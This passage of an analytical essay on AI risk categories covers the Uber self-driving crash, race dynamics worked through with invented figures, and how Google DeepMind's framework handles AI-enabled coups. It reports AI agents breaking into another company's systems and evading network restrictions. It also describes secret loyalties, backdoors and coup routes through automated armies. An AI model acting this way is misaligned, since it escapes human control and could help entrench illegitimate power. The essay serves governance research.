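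In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also feared for their unit, which Khosrowshahi was reportedly thinking of cutting because of its poor market prospects. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures.

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), came out nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article. It found that the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again and later a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been. It could not determine that she was crossing the road, and its designers had made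 no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before impact. The commentators who first blamed the car's vision were therefore partly right, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's statement that the car detected her early enough to brake is true of the sensors but not of the software that interpreted their data.

"The emergency brake was off" describes two separate decisions. Uber had programmed its own system to wait one second whenever it calculated that it needed to brake very hard, so that it could check the hazard or the human could take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. The alarm in Tempe came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber told investigators that it had added the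 delay so that false detections wouldn't make the car swerve or brake violently.

The other decision was to have Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake unit had no way to resolve conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the braking system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit Herzberg at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a British testing organisation that re-created the crash with a dummy also found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

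The pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described may still have played a part, since a car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there makes a poor demonstration ride. But the evidence for this comes from employees who spoke to Business Insider, and even they called it only part of the motive. After the crash, Uber changed its radars' frequency, agreed with Volvo which system should take priority, and had both running when it resumed testing nine months later. The technical conflict was real, but these changes suggest that Uber could have solved it earlier if it had thought the effort worthwhile.

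The NTSB also described a more direct trade of safety for speed. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez started her training as a note-taker and began working alone that October.

Her phone was streaming a television show on the night of the crash. She spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it, and she looked up roughly one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

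Uber soon settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If she completed it, the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanour. The NTSB's finding differs in kind from the court's judgment because the agency investigates to prevent accidents and by law does not assign blame.

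### Whose behaviour would have changed the risk

Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had watched the road, but a more careful operator in her place would have made only one car safer on one shift. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, and research on automation consistently shows that people monitor reliable machines badly, and do worse as the machines fail less often. Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode without a crash like this one. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban, although it rarely checked the cameras inside its cars.

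Competition explains why Uber took the risk, but Uber could have removed most of it alone by keeping the second operator, watching the video or solving the radar problem. So the crash passes the counterfactual test for an operator, as it did for an engineer, but fails it for the company. If Uber had slowed down, its competitors would still have tested their own cars, but they would not have sent out Uber's cars with the brakes restricted, which most discussions of racing overlook.

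The Uber case gives some support to the claim in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the pressures behind drift work through a firm's own safety processes. Uber had a phone rule, cameras, training and disciplinary procedures, and it rewarded Vasquez for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. But it had no safety division or formal safety plan, and it applied its drug-testing policy sporadically. The case is therefore better evidence that a firm can drift when it neglects its procedures than that a firm can drift while following all of them.

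Within a country, Zwetsloot and Dafoe expect legislatures, agencies and courts to change competitive pressures by regulating and assigning liability, and they think the main obstacle is that regulators lack resources and competence. In Arizona, the problem was simply that the state required very little. A 2015 executive order let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission, and by the time of the NTSB's report the state still had no process for approving tests. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety reports but did not require them, and did not assess the ones it received.

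A rule can also make incentives worse. California requires developers of self-driving cars to report each year how often their systems disengage (hand control back to a human). Critics cited by the NTSB point out that a developer could lower its reported figure by letting the car drive itself for longer in doubtful situations, which would increase the danger.

### Weapons and the rival who moves first

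No government has authority over countries the way Arizona's has over Uber. Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with autonomous weapons, which carry an obvious risk of accidents but react faster than people. They quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would adopt such weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

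Work's position differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma because he would prefer restraint as long as the other side also holds back. He fears being the only one without the weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each state values mutual restraint at 3, building the weapons alone at 2, mutual building at 1, and being the only one without them at 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 3p on average and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, so restraint is better when p is above one half. This matters for policy because two states with identical and fairly peaceful preferences could end up with or without the weapons, depending on how much they trust each other.

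Better inspection could solve this problem without any punishment, because a state that can see its rival holding back has no reason to build. In a true Prisoner's Dilemma, though, inspection alone achieves nothing. Inspection is also difficult because software is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and an autonomous weapon may look identical to one that a human controls. Kilian writes that every party had regarded unrestricted submarine warfare as unthinkable before Germany began it in the First World War, and that the first use changed what the others would do. If he is right, the restraint that Work described may last only until one state breaks it.

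### What competitive pressure is

Dafoe's 2020 essay argued that if competitors can gain by sacrificing safety, they can also gain by sacrificing anything else people value, such as privacy or equality. He called the result value erosion. In the discussion under the essay, he defined competitive pressure more precisely than talk of races usually does, as how much a competitor's chance of winning rises when it invests a little more while its rival's investment stays fixed.

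Under this definition, a pure lottery creates no competitive pressure, because effort makes no difference. There is also almost no pressure on a competitor so far ahead or behind that a little more effort won't change the result. Pressure is greatest when rivals are close and investment reliably improves performance. The short leads in AI capability since 2024 suggest that the leading developers are in that situation. As pressure rises, Dafoe expects some competitors to drop out and the rest to put more into winning and less into everything else.

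One reader objected that competition often makes products safer. Buyers pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and manufacturers advertise their safety. He thought competition reduces safety mainly when the danger falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. He argued that AI safety would not be a big problem if advanced AI threatened only its developers and customers. Another commenter replied that car makers took decades to make seat belts standard. The objector answered that only 2 percent of Ford's buyers had chosen seat belts when they cost 27 dollars extra, so the companies were giving customers what they wanted.

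Dafoe agreed with part of this. Competition rewards safety that helps a developer win, so he uses "safety" to mean only the rest, which protects the developer or the world without improving the product. He accepted that harm to third parties can make a race much worse, but held that a race can be harmful without it because each competitor's extra effort lowers the others' chances. In some contests, all the competitors put in resources and only one wins, so they use up a great deal even when they risk only their own resources.

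Both were right, but about different harms. A race can waste effort without harming outsiders, because developers can exhaust themselves or take risks with their own companies. But most people care about AI races because of the danger to the public, which is the kind of harm the objector described. Herzberg was neither Uber's customer nor its employee, so passengers' willingness to pay for a safe ride would not have protected her. Making developers pay for the harm they do to others could correct the objector's problem even if the race went on, provided the harm is small enough for the developer to survive and pay, which no company could do after a catastrophe.

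### Ten developers, two or one

The counterfactual test assumes that one actor's restraint changes little, but whether that is true depends on how many actors there are. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten developers are building powerful AI and each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1 percent. If one developer stops, it falls to 1 − 0.95^9, or 37.0 percent. By giving up its whole project, that developer removes about a thirteenth of the risk.

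With only two developers, the total risk is 9.75 percent, and if one stops it falls to 5 percent, so a single decision removes almost half. With one developer, stopping brings the risk to zero. The risk per developer is the same throughout, yet under the counterfactual test the total risk counts as structural when there are many developers and not when there is one. With one developer, the risk depends on that developer's competence and motives, which are the concerns of the accident and misuse perspectives.

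These figures assume that nobody takes over the abandoned work. If one of ten developers stops and its rivals take on its engineers, its customers and the risk that comes with the work, the total stays near 40.1 percent. With two developers, the remaining one might do the work of both, leaving the total at 9.75 percent. A sole developer has no rival to take over its work, but one may appear if its withdrawal leaves a profitable gap.

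The total risk also depends on whether developers fail independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed method and would fail together, the total risk would be only 5 percent, but one developer's withdrawal would not reduce it, and they would have to fix the method instead. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, because they read the same research and hire from one another.

In a second illustration, developers race for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A developer that spends x while the others together spend Y can expect to gain 100x/(x + Y) − x. It should keep spending until the next unit adds only one unit to its expected winnings, which happens when 100Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If all n developers are alike, each spends 100(n − 1)/n².

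| Developers | Each spends | Total spending | Each one's expected gain | Total if one drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 88.9 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | almost 0 |
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 100 | 0 |

In a simple model where developers compete for a prize worth 100, ten developers together use up 90 competing, and two use up 50. Fewer competitors therefore waste less, and restraint by any one of them has a larger effect. If one of ten drops out, the others speed up slightly and the total they use up hardly changes, but if one of two drops out, the race ends.

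But each of the two developers spends 25, while each of the ten spends only 9. By Dafoe's definition, a merger that leaves two close rivals puts more pressure on each than a race among ten does, because each can win more of the prize. If the money comes out of safety, the two survivors may each be less careful than any of the original ten. They would have to be much less careful to cancel the benefit of having fewer developers, since two developers match the 40.1 percent risk of ten only if each has a 22.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

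The result also depends on how strongly extra spending raises the chance of winning. If the highest spender always won, cutting the field from ten equal rivals to two would not reduce total spending, because either group would on average spend the full value of the prize. Only a developer with a clear lead or no rivals would spend less.

Partial restraint does better in the original contest. If one of two rivals cuts its spending from 25 to 10 and the other sees this, the other's best response is to cut to 21.6, because it no longer needs to spend so much. Total spending falls from 50 to 31.6, while the first developer's expected gain falls only from 25 to 21.6. A developer that expects its own slowdown to make its rival speed up must be assuming a different kind of contest.

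### Concentration as a remedy

A regulator that wants to slow a race could therefore try to reduce the number of developers in it. In the first illustration, going from ten developers to two cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40.1 to 9.75 percent. Two developers can also monitor each other more easily than ten can, because two form only one pair and ten form 45.

A rule that made all ten developers safer could reduce the total risk about as much as eliminating eight of them, without concentrating power in the two that remain. If the rule cut each developer's risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, the total would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6 percent. If only one developer adopted the standard, the total would fall only to 37.6 percent, which supports the collective norms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend. But a regulator would find it hard to enforce the rule on ten companies, some of them abroad, and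 that difficulty is the main reason concentration looks attractive.

Concentration has a disadvantage that the catastrophe figures leave out, because they count every failure as equally bad. Suppose ten independent suppliers each run a tenth of the world's essential AI services, and each has a 5 percent chance of a severe failure. The expected loss is 5 percent of services. If one supplier with the same 5 percent chance runs everything, the expected loss is still 5 percent, but the chance of losing everything at once rises from about one in ten trillion to one in twenty. With ten suppliers, at least one would almost always be left to carry on the work and help repair the damage.

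A sole developer has less reason to rush, but also less reason to respond to outside concerns. Customers cannot leave for a safer product, outside researchers cannot compare its failures with a competitor's, and the government may depend on it too much to punish it. If its leaders have bad intentions, nobody else has similar systems with which to resist them. Concentration can thus weaken the structural causes of a catastrophe while making one actor's mistakes or malice matter far more.

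### Pausing alone in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise of unilateral restraint, to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to the counterfactual test in a company's own policy. The company's pause removes little risk if a rival would build the same system at the same time, and more if the company is far ahead. Dafoe's slope leads to the same advice for a different reason, since a developer with a large lead can slow down without losing. But leads are short, and each developer judges its own. If every developer follows the rule and none has a significant lead, none pauses, even if all would prefer that everyone did.

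OpenAI then did pause some of its training. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then suspended part of its training for two weeks and, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause further training of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

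OpenAI's pauses contradict a strong version of the structural argument, which holds that competition makes it impossible for a leading developer to stop. But the pauses addressed the risk that OpenAI's own agents would escape again, which OpenAI alone controlled, just as Uber alone controlled its cars' brakes. They did much less about the general risk from ever more capable models, because other developers continued to introduce them. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported that Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. The counterfactual test therefore gives different results for the two risks, even at the same company in the same month.

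OpenAI's reasons for stopping are also compatible with competition. An agent that attacks other companies brings lawsuits, investigations and a damaged reputation, so caution may have been partly in OpenAI's commercial interest, as the objector under Dafoe's essay would expect. This does not show that a developer would pause over a danger its customers and regulators had not yet noticed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Starting with evaluators makes sense under the counterfactual test, because a company can learn something about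 its own models this way whatever its rivals do, while coordination achieves nothing unless other companies take part.

According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. His reply is reasonable if the main danger is a flaw in a company's own model, but it does not address concerns about what the whole field will have built in two years.

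On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It therefore lacks a credible way to punish violators, which is one of the conditions Zwetsloot and Dafoe set for a working norm. President Trump said the same day that he would never "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, so companies have little reason to expect the government to punish violations. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, but they have not agreed on any limits that either could verify.

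### Causes that work in a circle

Competition and AI also affect each other, and Kilian's three types of structural risk help to trace how. Releasing a model before testing it because a competitor is about to release one falls under his structural causes, and so does the Uber crash as Zwetsloot and Dafoe interpret it.

Kilian's less familiar example is the custom among programmers of publishing their work openly. He grants that openness spreads power beyond a few large companies, as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued. But anyone can remove the safety training from a model whose weights are public, and the developer cannot recall a dangerous version. The custom developed for ordinary software, and nobody designed it to cause harm. Kilian thinks some degrees of openness between full release and secrecy would avoid the worst outcomes.

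Kilian's examples of AI system causes include a drug discovery system that researchers repurposed to generate thousands of possible chemical weapons in under six hours. Anyone who acted on such a list would be misusing AI, but Kilian argues that the system had lowered the barrier for many people at once. He also includes social media, on the theory that algorithms that select content slowly change what people want and push some towards extremes. He calls this a widespread belief, and his evidence for large political effects, such as the Brexit vote, does not establish how much the algorithms contributed.

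Kilian's main example of a feedback loop is the AI race. Companies deploy early to stay ahead. Governments see strategic value in the technology and invest more, which gives companies further reason to hurry. China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and its army increased Western distrust, and US restrictions on advanced chips followed. He says those restrictions encouraged a black market in chips and faster development of Chinese ones.

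An invented calculation shows why a feedback loop between rivals deserves separate attention. Suppose that each unit of acceleration by one side provokes 0.8 units from the other, which provokes 0.64 in return, and so on. An initial push of 1 unit then produces a total of 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5 units. If each side reduced its response by a quarter, to 0.6, the total would halve to 2.5, even though the initial push was unchanged. If only one side did so, the total would fall by less.

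Kilian admits that sorting cases into the three types is something of a chicken-and-egg problem, and the types do not show which loop is strongest or where to interrupt it. But his account of races includes a step that the two illustrations leave out, in which governments in a hurry buy from the companies that already lead and become dependent on them. A race that began with many competitors may then end with a few winners, which governments are less able to regulate because of that dependence.

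## Deliberate seizure of power: between misuse and structure

Kilian's race ends with governments depending on a few winning companies, though nobody in it sets out to take power. The head of such a company or government might deliberately use AI to take control of a state illegitimately. The counterfactual test seems to make this case easy to classify, because the takeover would not happen if the planner changed their mind. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 definitions it is misuse, which covers any unethical use. In 2025 Dafoe helped write a different set of definitions at Google DeepMind, and a takeover planned by the people who control the AI fits none of them well.

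### Google DeepMind's four areas

Rohin Shah, Dafoe and 28 colleagues published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Shah and colleagues require it to match the top 1 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they consider only harms large enough to damage humanity significantly. They group risks by the countermeasures that work against them, so the grouping depends on which party, if any, intends harm.

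In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses one to attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving answers that it knows are wrong but that human checkers will accept. Here, a system counts as knowing the reason for its output if someone could in principle find that reason in the system or its training, even if the system could not state it.

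A mistake happens when a short series of an AI system's outputs directly causes harm that the system did not foresee and the developer did not intend. For example, an AI system running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented these harms.

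This last definition is close to the counterfactual test, except that it includes AI systems among the actors. But Shah and colleagues ask whether a change would have prevented the harm, not whether it would have lowered the risk. The example of the avalanche hikers shows that these two questions can have different answers.

### One order, four definitions

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company orders its best system to help her take control of a state. The system breaks into the army's command network, forges messages that turn ministers against one another, and plans which buildings her supporters should occupy. It understands the plan's purpose and works exactly as the company trained it to.

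A seizure of power by the head of an AI company most resembles misuse, because she deliberately uses AI to cause harm. But Shah and colleagues count a harmful use as misuse only if it goes against the developer's intent, and here the user runs the developer. If her intent is the company's intent, the seizure doesn't fit their definition.

Misalignment doesn't fit this case for the same reason, since the system does what its developer wants. Shah and colleagues explain that one could rule out misalignment by learning everything the system knew when it produced an output and correctly judging the output acceptable. The chief executive could read the entire plan and approve it. If "correctly" means by the standards of a decent person, she would be judging wrongly, but the fault would be hers because the system is still obeying her.

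The takeover is not a mistake either, because the system predicts the result. The user could hide the purpose by splitting the plan into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of the system, each without information about the others' tasks. Shah and colleagues still would not call the takeover a mistake, because they exclude cases in which the user intended the harm.

A deliberate seizure of power also does not fit their description of structural risks as harms that no human or AI intends. They add that the causes of structural risks develop slowly enough that people would in principle have plenty of time to respond, whereas a takeover might take only days. The takeover would also not have happened if the chief executive had behaved differently.

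Their section on risk areas touches on deliberate seizure of power twice but doesn't clearly classify it. Under misuse, they warn that AI may concentrate power in the hands of the individuals who control it, because someone who can automate many actions needs less help from other people. They write that a person can use one car as a weapon today and might use a fleet in future. But their main examples of severe misuse are persuasion, cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangerous research, and the developer's own leadership is not the adversary in any of them. Under structural risks, they list the possibility that AI could make a dictatorship very stable and hard to reverse. So the paper has a category for the regime that follows a successful takeover but no clear category for the takeover itself, even though a dictator intends both.

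The size of the gap depends on what "the developer" means. If an engineer secretly used the system for a coup, she would be acting against the company's intent, and the case would be ordinary misuse. One could say the same of a chief executive who hides her plan from the board and breaks the company's published rules. This reading holds while the board and the rules still constrain her to some extent, but not once she controls the board, can rewrite the rules and decides what the next model learns.

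Governments raise the same difficulty. A president who used a purchased AI system to stage a coup, in violation of the seller's terms, would be misusing it. If the seller had approved, or if the state had built the system itself, no developer would object. The definition of misuse therefore covers a plotter who lacks full control of the AI but excludes one who has it, who is probably more dangerous.

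Shah and colleagues write that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and that many real scenarios will mix several. Their example is a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the company. Mixing areas does not immediately help classify the chief executive's plan, because no part of it is misuse or misalignment by their definitions. There is nothing to mix until one separates the plan from the conditions that make it possible.

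### How a small group could take over

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state, including an established democracy. Plotters have always needed human helpers, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody, and AI could replace them. Davidson also expects gradual disempowerment to end in power concentration.

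Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 officers and officials, each of whom would agree with a probability of 80 percent. The chance that all 20 agree is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. If AI systems could replace 15 of them, the chance would rise to 0.8^5, or 33 percent, and a plotter who needed nobody would not face this obstacle. Real officers do not decide independently, since many will join whichever side looks likely to win. This raises a bold plotter's chances above 1 percent, but it also means that a few early refusals can stop a coup, a risk the plotter would avoid by relying on AI systems instead of those people.

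Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could have this effect. One is singular loyalty, where leaders of an army or government replace staff with AI systems that answer only to them. Another is secret loyalty, where the people who build a system make it serve them while it appears to serve everyone. A military robot might pass every security test, then help its makers take power after the army has deployed it. The last is exclusive access, where a few officials or company leaders have capabilities in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design that nobody else can match.

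Somebody has to deliberately build a secret loyalty into an AI system, most likely knowing that it is illegitimate. The loyalty then becomes a condition of the system, and it is dangerous because the other people relying on the system don't know about it. It could outlast the person who planted it, and the system might pass it on if it helped to train its successors.

Singular loyalty can arise without anyone planning it as a step towards a coup. An army that buys obedient drones for their reliability may end up with systems that obey whoever holds the top post. That leader or a successor could later stage a coup by giving an order that the systems carry out because no one specified which orders they should refuse. But a leader who replaces officials with loyal machines is already carrying out a plan, so singular loyalty can also be created deliberately.

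Caution can also lead to exclusive access. Shah and colleagues propose restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users as one countermeasure against misuse. This keeps criminals from using the capabilities, but it also leaves a small group in control of them, possibly with no outside oversight. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could lead to a catastrophe, treats neither concentrated nor widespread access as automatically safe. The result depends on whether anyone can hold the people with access to account and contest their decisions.

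*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which examines what might happen if AI greatly sped up technological progress, describes how attackers could take over the systems that control an automated army. They could use political subversion, backdoors (hidden ways in that a developer or intruder leaves in the software), instructions that an insider plants, or hacking. The attackers might be foreign enemies, people at the companies that built the weapons, or people already in office who seize powers they have no right to, which political scientists call a self-coup. Hacking an automated army would be especially attractive because the attacker could use the weapons as well as disable them.

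The foreign enemy is an ordinary misuser, and so are the company's staff if they act without the company's knowledge. Only people at the top of the organisation that controls the AI fall between misuse and structural risk. But all of them need an army that obeys whoever sends the commands. A state would be harder for any of them to capture if it kept enough human soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order.

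### Alignment and the people in control

The chief executive would need a reliable system to carry out her plan, so some research that makes AI safer might also make a coup easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this tension for AGI, which it defines as AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a misaligned AGI might well take over. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so it would have a reason to acquire them, and it might be able to overpower everyone who objected. If AGI were aligned, the people it obeyed could use that ability to subjugate everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that nobody can be trusted with so much power.

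The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that this danger follows from the definition of alignment, since a completely aligned system does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, arguing that the result depends on whose goals the system follows, a group they call the alignment target. A system aligned only with a company's leadership would give no weight to anyone else's interests, but if the target included every being whose interests matter morally, there would be no one outside it to wrong.

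However, they doubt that a broad target would offer much protection in practice, because whoever controls a model can change it. Developers shape a model's behaviour by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Constitutional AI replaces the human raters with an AI model, and its developers at Anthropic acknowledged that it could make it easier to train "pernicious systems". Other techniques insert representations of concepts such as honesty into a model's internal activity, and could insert dishonesty in the same way. A small amount of further training can also undo earlier safety training.

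Anyone who can talk to a model can try to trick it into breaking its rules. Retraining it requires more access, and editing its internal activity requires the model itself, which normally only the developer has. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore consider misuse by designers the most straightforward scenario. They note that current developers do not train models to obey every order, even from the developers themselves, but this depends on the developers' good will or on someone controlling them tightly. A dictator, a government or a corporation could also force the designers to obey it.

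Better alignment can make it more likely that people seize power while making a takeover less likely overall. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that AGI takes over 40 percent of the time if it fails to follow its controllers, and that controllers seize power 10 percent of the time if they can rely on it. If alignment succeeds half the time, the chance of a takeover is 20 percent by AI and 5 percent by its controllers, or 25 percent in all. If alignment succeeds nine times in ten, these become 4 and 9 percent, or 13 percent in all. But if controllers who can rely on AGI seized power 60 percent of the time, the same improvement would raise the total from 50 to 58 percent. The added risk from people is therefore a reason to restrain those in control, but it is a reason against alignment research only if they are more dangerous than misaligned AI.

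Developers could instead try to build AGI that refuses to help anyone with a coup. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that a superhuman system with a firm goal of resisting misuse would mostly succeed. But customers want assistants that do what they ask, and many safety researchers want systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or change their goals. People with that ability could also give a system dangerous goals. A system that resisted every change by its developer would stop a chief executive from doing this, but nobody could fix its goals if they were subtly wrong.

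Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They examined only a few techniques, mainly on language models, in a young field whose methods may soon change. They say that present techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they don't estimate by how much. Some research may avoid the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions and does not install new goals, so they see no equally direct way for it to lead to a misuse catastrophe.

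They find the trade-off less often in social and political measures. Slowing a race, requiring outsiders to assess risks before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm could each reduce both dangers, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. They consider publishing a model's weights an uncertain exception, since it gives more people the chance to misuse the model but prevents a small group from having sole access to it.

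A coup could also let misaligned AI take over. A reader commenting on the forum post for *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that someone attempting a coup has to trust the AI systems to seize power and cannot easily have humans check them at the same time. This would give a misaligned system the opportunity it had been waiting for. The chief executive's order would then lead to a misalignment catastrophe, the reverse of Shah and colleagues' example, in which the AI system recruits the human. The commenter added that if the systems did hand power back to the chief executive, that would be evidence that alignment had worked.

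### Widening misuse

The simplest way to close the gap is to count harmful use by the developer's own leaders as misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung already do this, since their misusers include designers and whoever controls them. An earlier definition of malicious use, which Shah and colleagues cite as similar to their own, also does not mention the developer's wishes. It covers any individual or organisation that deploys AI to undermine the security of others, which would include the chief executive. Widening misuse in this way would restore an older meaning that the clause about the developer's intent had narrowed.

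That clause has a practical purpose, however. A company needs some benchmark for deciding which uses to block, and its own rules provide one. Without the clause, someone has to decide independently what makes a use illegitimate. This is easy when a chief executive captures a parliament by force. It is harder when an elected president has AI systems draft emergency decrees, which a constitution may allow in a real crisis and forbid otherwise. A court could decide such a case, but a developer's safety team would have neither the authority nor the facts.

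The countermeasures also differ, and Shah and colleagues defined their areas to group similar countermeasures together. The developer defends against outside misusers by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring how people use it, and deciding who gets access. The developer's chief executive can have the refusals trained away, decide who sees the monitoring reports, and give herself access. Shah and colleagues also propose limiting how many people can access the model's weights on their own. This would help against a lone insider, but less against someone who can order the staff to act together.

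Someone outside her control therefore has to provide part of the defence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI projects adopt and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to oversee these projects more closely and to buy AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. Rules and audits target particular acts, and how well an audit works depends on how independent the auditor is. Sharing systems and using several suppliers change the conditions that make a seizure possible, so they would still help if an act went undetected. A broader misuse category could include all these measures, but they would then divide into two groups, each for a different defender.

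### Power concentration as its own category

The other solution is to make power concentration a category alongside the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* groups coups, automated bureaucracies that obey a dictator, and economic concentration under one heading. *The AI Risk Spectrum* covers corporations and states together in a subsection on power concentration, on the grounds that their routes differ but lead to similar outcomes, in which individuals have less agency and a few actors hold control.

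The main advantage of studying power concentration is that it covers both a deliberate takeover and the slow, unplanned concentration that may come before it. Suppose a government spends ten years replacing tax inspectors, police analysts and border guards with obedient AI systems, for ordinary budgetary reasons. In the eleventh year, a new president orders those systems to arrest the opposition. An analyst who looks only for misuse would find nothing to report in the first ten years, but one who studies power concentration could warn in the third year that the government was removing people who might refuse such an order, while it was still easy to keep them.

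But a power concentration category would sort risks by outcome, whereas the others sort them by cause. If a thief stole a model and used it to overthrow a government, the case would count as both misuse and power concentration. Shah and colleagues already allow overlap, so it is acceptable in principle, but it makes the categories less useful for choosing a countermeasure. Power concentration would include both coups, which criminal prosecutors can deal with, and monopolies, which competition authorities can deal with, though neither institution is much use for the other's problem.

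Concentration is also not a harm in the way that a coup is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives it its own heading too, but cautions that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent loss of power. Anyone who claims that it will lead to either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. In the invented government, they fail because the president's systems have replaced the people who could have refused her orders. When a company has a large market share, customers might still leave, courts might still enforce the law, and someone might release a free model within months.

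### Leaving the scheme as it is

Shah and colleagues might reasonably keep their risk areas as they are. Their paper is technical, and a method for training or monitoring a model can do little about an owner who orders her staff not to use it. Classifying her plan to seize power as a structural risk would not have changed their work either, because they set those risks aside.

The existing risk areas cover more of the problem than the chief executive's case suggests. An employee who uses the company's model for a coup is a misuser. If the employee plants a secret loyalty in the model, the model knowingly acts against the company's intent. That is misalignment, and methods for finding hidden goals might detect it. The chief executive's exclusive access and the army's obedient drones fit the structural area, because changing one person would not remove them. Only her decision fits none of the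 areas. Adding a category for it would not make the other countermeasures work better, and any new list would also leave some cases out.

The scheme works less well as a checklist for dividing responsibility. A regulator that assigned one office to each of the four areas would have nobody in charge of watching the developers' leaders, and the misuse and misalignment offices might rely on those leaders for information. A caveat in the original paper would not help if the regulator copied only the list. Widening the misuse category to cover deliberate takeovers is probably the better fix here, provided that the office responsible for insiders is independent of the developer. The regulator would still need somebody to follow the ten years of unplanned automation, which an office looking for bad intent would not notice.

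## Who is responsible when the cause is structural

In that hypothetical government, the people who automated the tax office and the border patrols did not mean to help a later president arrest her opponents. When a harm results from many ordinary decisions like these, it can seem that nobody is responsible.

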